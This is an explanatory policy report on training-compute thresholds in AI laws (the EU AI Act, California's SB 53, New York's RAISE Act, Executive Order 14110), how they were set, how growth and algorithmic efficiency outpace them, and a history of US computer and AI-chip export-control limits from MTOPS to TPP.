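A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. The standard estimate is therefore:

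training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and by 1.56 × 10^13 tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of large models. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and well under California's.

The formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

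If a company hasn't published these figures, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' capacity used. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from its hardware and training time.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempted answers and learns from the successful ones, and generating them takes compute. SB 53 counts the compute for reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model. The AI Act's preamble goes further and includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

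A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records, but outsiders often can't tell which side of a threshold the model is on. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list as high-precision estimates, and it could not rule out another 22. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly the whole range between the EU's threshold and California's. Regulators have the same problem if they doubt a company's figure. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical way to check them.

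### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. Companies that trained a model with more compute than this, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

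No known model had reached 10^26 at the time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the threshold as larger than any previous training run and says it was meant to rise over time so that it would affect only a few systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data.

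EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. The largest models of the time had already passed it. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 and that of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that month, at 5.0 × 10^25. The American threshold, by contrast, was meant for the next generation of models.

California law still uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations, although the executive order that introduced it was revoked. The state's SB 1047 bill used the threshold in 2024, and SB 53 repeats the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations". Under SB 53, any company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state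 summaries of their internal risk assessments.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Report training, security and test results to the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, until the order's revocation in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | European Commission |
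| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports on new models, report incidents; large companies also publish a safety plan | California's legislature |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with a $500 million revenue test | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | New York's legislature |

### How growth overtook the numbers

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November). At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months, slightly faster than Epoch AI estimated in 2025.

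The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If legislators had then raised their thresholds to 10^27 FLOP, one doubling above Grok 4, the crossing-time formula implies that the largest runs would have passed the new threshold 5.2 months later, in December 2025. A threshold of 10^28 FLOP, 4.3 doublings above Grok 4, would last about 22 months, until May 2027.

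On the same trend, the largest training run today would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4, but nobody outside the companies has identified a run that large. Developers may have stopped publishing enough detail for an estimate, or they may be using more of their chips for other purposes. Growth in training compute will also have to slow eventually unless chip supply grows faster. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, which can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips forever.

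The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models 32 months after negotiators chose the 10^25 threshold. The rules began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement started a year later (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). If training compute grew fivefold each year, it would have increased by a factor of about 70 over those 32 months.

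Computing also gets cheaper, so smaller companies can afford training runs that cross a fixed threshold. If a chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs $140 million. *Trends in AI* reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that continues and rental prices fall at the same rate, the $140 million run will cost about $28 million in four years. California's revenue test would then spare a small company the heaviest duties, but the AI Act has no revenue test for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

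### How many models the thresholds cover

Kumar and Manning made their forecast in April 2025. They expected the world's total AI compute to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 40% of it would go to training published models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold. A month later, Epoch AI published a projection that counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record.

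| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimated | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, projected by Epoch AI | Not given here | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, projected by Kumar and Manning | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030, projected by Epoch AI | Not given here | Over 200 (61 to 528) |

Epoch AI's list of 33 named models above 10^25 dates from about mid-2025, which is too early to test these forecasts. Bertuzzi (April 2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the following months. This estimate fits the forecasts but is not a count of models.

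Kumar and Manning warn that the number of models above a threshold differs from the number a regulator must supervise. Some Chinese models will never be on sale in Europe, and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. The regulator's number can also grow, because a company that modifies somebody else's model can take on duties of its own. That should be rare, because under the Commission's guidelines these duties normally apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

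The number of companies matters too, because one company can often use the same safety procedures for several models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made more than half of them. Even so, the EU unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If Kumar and Manning's median is right and the unit doesn't grow, it will have more than four models per staff member by the end of 2028.

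### When compute and capability come apart

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI lists o1 as probably above 10^25 FLOP, while V3 took a third of that and R1's extra training added comparatively little. The EU's threshold therefore probably covers o1 but not R1. Epoch AI also believes that OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini fell below 10^25. Inflection-2, an ordinary chatbot model from 2023, reached the threshold even though it is far weaker than any of these models.

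Better algorithms are one cause, but researchers disagree widely about how fast they reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that this compute halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared recent models with earlier ones of equal ability and found a median reduction of about tenfold a year. The individual comparisons ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the researchers considered the method quite unreliable.

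Algorithmic progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains at 2023 compute levels to two changes: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. At a small scale of 10^16 training FLOP, the gains could be as low as 20-fold over a decade, compared with a standard estimate of 22,000-fold. If future gains also depend on a few big ideas, a regulator can't predict from past averages when a threshold will become outdated.

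Distillation is another cause. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with far less training. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distilled model's computing costs exceeded $5 million.

Training compute can also rise without a matching gain in capability. A company with millions of users may train a small model for much longer than usual because small models are cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can make a model ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training. A developer trying to save on electricity and chips could therefore take a model that would have needed 10^24 FLOP over the EU's threshold.

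The opposite trade is more worrying. A developer can train a model less and have it use more compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that does this. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would put the model below every threshold now in force. Ansari points out that none of these laws attaches duties to the compute a model uses when it runs.

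Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The 13-fold figure reflects what users pay to run models, so it is not a rate at which training compute could fall. Prices include profit margins and the cost of chips, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium while a level of performance is new. They found that the cost to users fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold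 on another. For models with public weights, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about 3.2-fold a year to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

The falling cost of running AI models matters for training-compute thresholds mainly because users can run the models more for the same money. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the money that paid for one attempt at a problem pays for 13 attempts a year later and 169 the year after. Extra attempts help most where the user can easily check the answer, as in programming or searching for a way into a computer system.

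Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. A much smaller model may therefore soon be able to do whatever a government fears from one above its threshold.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

Belfield expected the threshold to rise so that governments could concentrate on the few largest systems. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments wanting to prevent dangerous models would have to lower it as algorithms improve. Both conclusions follow from the evidence because the two writers want to use the threshold for different purposes.

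Whether the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to track. To keep pace with the largest training runs, the Commission would have to multiply it by five for each of the three years since December 2023, which gives 1.25 × 10^27. To keep covering models as capable as those that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, it would have to divide the threshold each year by the rate of algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates of that rate from 3 to 60 times a year. Even the slowest gives a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23, more than 3,000 times lower than the first figure.

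| Purpose of the threshold | Assumed change per year | What 10^25 would become after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the largest training runs | Multiply by 5 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Keep covering 2023's level of capability | Divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| The same | Divide by 10 | 10^22 |
| The same | Divide by 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row is hard to believe, because nobody has built anything like GPT-4 with a fortieth of the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page. Belfield puts GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The fastest estimates probably describe short bursts of progress or unusual pairs of models. But even dividing by 3 each year and dividing by 10 each year give results that differ by a factor of 37 after three years, so a regulator that tried to hold capability constant would be guessing.

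A threshold as low as 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would also cover a huge number of models, including much of what universities and small companies train. Most of these models would be no more dangerous than a chatbot from 2023. Society may have adapted to that level of capability by now, which would leave little reason to keep regulating it. If society can't adapt to a danger, such as help with a biological weapon, the capability level that matters stays the same while the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. Barnett expects that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

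### Who can change the numbers, and whether they have

The European Commission can change the 10^25 training-compute threshold without a new law. Paragraph 3 of *Article 51, EU AI Act* requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission decides when that is. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object to a change, and either can extend that period by another three months.

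The paragraph gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware makes large training runs common, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission can therefore move the threshold either way and still claim to be following the text.

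The Commission has not yet changed the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Bertuzzi wrote that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but in September Ansari's *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force. So far, the Commission's power to act quickly has not changed the threshold any faster than an ordinary amendment would have.

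Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies legal certainty. A company that starts a training run needs to know which duties will apply when the run ends. Choosing a new number is also a problem. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommend 10^26 with periodic reviews. That would bring the EU into line with California and New York. It would also have exempted most of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, where only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. The trend in training compute suggests that the largest runs passed that number long ago.

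The Commission can also designate individual models below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its ability to act on its own and how many people and businesses use it. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The designation power could cover a model like R1, but there is no public record of the Commission using it. According to LexisNexis, the Commission gave low priority in 2026 to developing the criteria for systemic risk, although this work would make designations easier to defend.

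Only a new law can change California's compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer need updating, and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check this. These criteria favour a threshold based on compute over one based on capability, because nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists.

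The department's first assessment is due in less than four weeks, so the process cannot have affected the law yet. If the department recommends a new threshold in January and legislators pass a bill during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Training compute would have grown fivefold in the meantime. SB 1047 would have allowed faster changes by letting a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but legislators left that power out of SB 53. New York's threshold is also set by statute.

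### Compute as a first filter

Belfield accepts that governments would do better to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. By then somebody may have misused or stolen it. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips, so a compute threshold lets a government ask for security measures and tests in advance.

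Compute is also unusually easy to observe. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why researchers favour it: large training runs need buildings and power that others can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing, but nobody has comparable records of how good a company's algorithms are.

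Complying with the threshold was also cheap, at least when Belfield wrote. Only a few companies could afford training runs near the threshold, and only once or twice a year, and testing cost little compared with training. This argument weakens as the largest runs outgrow a fixed threshold. Testing that costs $2 million would add about 1.4% to the cost of a $140 million training run, but about 14% to the cost of a $14 million one.

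Critics doubt that compute thresholds select the right models, even among those trained with the most compute. *Beyond Training* cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker's view that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Ansari agrees that compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but would keep the thresholds to find models that deserve a closer look, and would add rules for how companies run those models.

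A compute threshold used as a first filter will misclassify some models, so it needs a second step to correct those mistakes. In the EU, a provider can ask for a harmless model above the threshold to be exempted, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it. California's SB 53 has no such step for individual models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model under that law, however dangerous it proves to be. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model, even if an older, smaller model can do all the same things.

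The two kinds of mistake also differ in seriousness. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to run some unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model below it may not be tested at all. This is a reason to keep the EU's threshold low and make it easy for ordinary models to get an exemption. But the Commission would have to examine each request, which would leave its 36 evaluators less time to look for dangerous models below the threshold.

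## Performance limits on exported computers and chips

Training-compute thresholds are only a few years old, but US export controls have used computing thresholds since the 1980s. A company needs a licence to sell certain countries a computer or chip that is faster than the threshold. These thresholds are set in operations per second, while AI laws count the total operations used in training. US officials raised the limit on computers about a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002. They later had to replace the measure, in 2006 for computers and in 2023 for AI chips.

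### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to keep powerful computers away from Soviet weapons designers and codebreakers. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control a list of about ten named machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, describes how a performance threshold replaced the list. The Commerce Department first proposed a threshold in 1988, equal to the top speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976. In 1991 the two governments settled on 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials could calculate a machine's MTOPS from its hardware specifications without running it.

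Ordinary office machines soon passed the limit of 195. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee complained that the company was building workstations above the limit. A year later the limit rose to 1,500. US officials had wanted 2,000, but they had to negotiate the figure with Japan.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licences, while countries such as Iran, in tier 4, could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel, and had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. The table shows the tier 3 limits from 1996 onward.

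| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The rise from 195 to 190,000 is almost ten doublings, or about one every 13 months, but the increases were uneven. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and then rose five times in 30 months. This happened because the government tended to put off reviews until pressure from industry built up, as Goodman and colleagues had already noticed in 1995.

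Faster computers were only one reason for the increases. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the 1993 proposal to raise the limit to 2,000 came from a government plan to promote exports. The four tiers were also a policy change, since under them the rules for a machine depended on who bought it.

### The 180-day wait and Apple's desktop

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Companies also sold machines without the required licences, including 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

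Congress reacted with a defence act, passed in November 1997, that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check on every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days.

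In autumn 1999 Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Americans could buy one in a shop, but a seller with a customer in India had to notify the government and wait. An official was then supposed to inspect the computer in person. Apple made a television advertisement showing the machine surrounded by tanks.

The president had announced in July that the notification level would rise to 6,500, but because of the 180-day wait it stayed at 2,000 until January 2000. Computer exporters supported a proposal for a shorter wait, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, and Congress cut it to 60 days that October. If computers double in speed every 13 months, they become about 38% faster in 180 days and about 11% faster in 60 days.

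The wait applied only to the notification level, so the president could raise the licence limit at once. The licence limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000, but exporters still had to give notice of sales of computers above 12,500 until the following February.

### The Stanford test

In 1995, Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to choose the limit. They reasoned that export controls make sense only if three conditions hold: some dangerous uses require a fast computer, some hostile country has the skill to pursue those uses, and governments can keep that country from getting such computers. The first condition gives the limit an upper bound, and the third gives it a lower bound.

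The lower bound for a licence limit is the performance of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control. A computer may be beyond control because thousands are in circulation and sellers have lost track of them, or because the hostile country can build its own. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a widely sold computer reached this point two years after its launch. A limit below the lower bound burdens honest exporters while the hostile country gets the computer anyway.

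The upper bound comes from asking people who ran military programs for the smallest computer that would do the job and looking up its MTOPS rating. It is the lowest of these ratings that is still above the lower bound. If the limit were higher, a buyer could get a computer good enough for that program without a licence.

If U is the performance of the fastest uncontrollable computer and R is the smallest requirement above it, the limit L should satisfy:

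U < L < R

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put U at about 4,200 MTOPS and projected how it would rise. They found one group of military uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another group started at about 10,000 MTOPS and included detailed weather forecasts for military operations.

| Year | Fastest uncontrollable computer (MTOPS) | Where the limit could go |
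|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 4,200 to 7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 4,800 to 7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 7,600 to 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Nowhere that would protect either group |

Once U passes 7,000, no limit can keep a hostile country from the uses that start there. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because controls can no longer keep the machines from that country, and raising it loses no protection that controls still provide. Officials then have to base the limit on the next group of uses, which starts at 10,000, and when U passes that, they need a more demanding use to justify any limit. Goodman and colleagues knew of some, such as a planned sonar system that would need at least 120,000 MTOPS. If no such use remains above U, the test gives no valid limit and the controls no longer serve their purpose.

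The computing power a task requires can also fall, because better software can do the same work on a smaller machine. By 1995 the two traditional reasons for the controls had largely disappeared, because a country could design a working nuclear weapon or do significant codebreaking with computers whose export nobody could control.

In January 1996, the government set the civilian limit at 7,000, the top of the valid range. According to the study's projection, that limit would become too low during 1997. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least once a year, but the government did not change the limit until July 1999, about two years after the projected date.

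### GAO's objections

The limit for military buyers, 2,000 MTOPS, was less than half the study's lower bound. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the limit.

GAO also doubted the lower bound. The study gave no firm test for when a machine became uncontrollable. For example, it suggested that sales might become hard to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. It said the cost of preventing leaks was too high but did not estimate it. GAO found that foreign companies offered tier 3 countries few unrestricted machines above 2,000 MTOPS because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

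That finding doesn't refute the study, which was mainly about American machines leaking through resellers and second-hand sales. But neither side had good figures on leaks, and the result depends heavily on them. Goodman and colleagues calculated that limits between 5,000 and 7,000 would start to become obsolete in 1996 if computers escaped control after one year instead of two.

GAO's other main criticism was that nobody had examined what hostile countries could do with the computers. The study covered only American military uses, because the US government had not systematically collected data on other countries' uses. An Energy Department study finished in June 1998 filled part of this gap, finding that India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear weapons, might now make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. If Goodman and colleagues were right about the lower bound,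 export limits could not prevent this danger, though it was real.

The evidence did not improve when the limits began to rise faster. The 1997 act required the president to tell Congress about every significant military use of the computers that a change in the limits would free from export controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the president's August 2000 report mentioned 22 uses, while a follow-up study by Goodman and two colleagues had identified 172 on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those 172 uses, 47 ran on machines between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one.

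The government had chosen 28,000 by looking at what manufacturers planned to sell. Manufacturers expected to be widely selling an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly higher. A limit only 8% above the next model's rating could not last long, and the president raised it to 85,000 the following January. IT World Canada reported that the next increase, to 190,000, was also based on a forecast, this time of computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough justification.

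### Why officials had to replace MTOPS

Raising the limit solved Apple's problem, because the old limit's only flaw was that ordinary computers had become fast enough to exceed it. By 2000 the controls had two other problems that no change to the limit could solve.

MTOPS ranked computers badly because it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two. Under a licence limit of 28,000 MTOPS, one computer could therefore need a licence while another that did more useful work did not.

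The other problem was clustering, or linking many cheap computers to work on one task. GAO reported that by 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set in August 2000. A buyer could have exceeded even a limit above 70,000 by adding more computers, and a limit low enough to cover the parts would have required exporters to get licences for ordinary PCs.

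On the Stanford test, clusters of 70,000 MTOPS would have put the lower bound above the performance needed for all 172 military uses that GAO counted. But that comparison overstated what clusters could do. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and Goodman and colleagues had found that clusters were unsuited to some work, such as processing sensor data in real time.

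Agreeing on a new measure took much longer than raising the old limit. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO in 2000 that MTOPS was outdated. Commerce's advisers examined three replacements, but none solved the clustering problem. Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2003) still found no consensus on a replacement. The United States also shared its list of controlled goods with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. Even changing the limit could be slow under this system. The group revised its list in December 2002, but the United States did not raise the level on its own list from 28,000 to 190,000 until December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

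In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFLOPS, a measure the Wassenaar countries had agreed the previous December. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second. The formula multiplies each processor's top speed by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised type common in supercomputers, and 0.3 for ordinary ones. A machine with 100 ordinary processors, each capable of 0.01 teraflops, scores 100 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3. With vector processors of the same speed it would score 0.9, above the new limit of 0.75.

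The new measure ranked machines better, but it added processors together only if they shared memory or used specially designed connecting hardware, so a cluster on an ordinary office network still did not count as one computer. The government had raised the MTOPS limit from 28,000 to 190,000 in 17 months, but it took more than five years after GAO's report to replace the measure. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's reasons for the new limit still did not fully meet the requirements of the 1997 act.

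### AI chips built to fit the limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a speed score of at least 4,800 and could also transfer at least 600 gigabytes of data a second to and from other chips. The speed score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Transfer speed matters in training because thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results.

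A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to change only one feature. Its A100 chip carried out 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and had connections of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same processing speed but connections of 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800 by slowing the connections of its newer H100 chip. The H800 had slower connections than the A100 but more than three times its processing speed, and Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

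BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection limit. A chip now needed a licence if its score, renamed total processing performance (TPP), was 4,800 or more. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and a customer could have rejoined them. Four chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 200 square millimetres, would pass a test of TPP alone, but their density of 8 is above the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

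Weaker chips also needed a licence if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fall just outside both conditions.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connections (GB a second) | Density | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
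| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The 2023 measure worked much better than the first. Nvidia had kept the A100's full processing speed in the A800, but it had to give up about 85% of the H100's to sell the H20. Nvidia could still improve features that BIS did not measure. The H20 moved data to and from its memory faster than the H100, which helps a model answer users quickly. A lower TPP limit would have stopped the H20, but BIS needed a limit on memory bandwidth to control this advantage directly.

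### Changes of policy and the rules in late 2026

Since 2025, most changes to the chip rules have come from shifts in policy. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant one, though the chip had not changed.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on exporting advanced chips to China. Officials now judge applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They previously presumed refusal for these chips, and still do for chips at or above either limit. Companies still need a licence, and sales of a chip to China cannot exceed half of its sales in the United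 States.

The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre company Introl, puts their TPP at 15,832 and 20,800, so the MI325X is 1% below the limit. BIS appears to have set the limit to fit existing chips, whereas in 2022 Nvidia adjusted its chips to fit the government's limits.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Technology can justify the change only if the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind, because such a limit has to rise whenever American chips improve. If the aim is to deny China a particular capability, better American chips are no reason to raise the limit. Under the Stanford test, the justification would depend on whether China could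 get equally fast chips anyway, or whether dangerous uses now need faster ones. BIS instead justified the rule by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, so the rule is a change of policy.

The latest change, in November 2026, concerns remote use of chips that never enter China. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributes the new rule to rapid advances in cloud computing. But remote access was already common in October 2022, so a change in technology does not explain why BIS waited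 four more years.

Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already providing this much have 90 days to get a licence, and that the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. The rule also extends licence requirements to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It formally repeals most of the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

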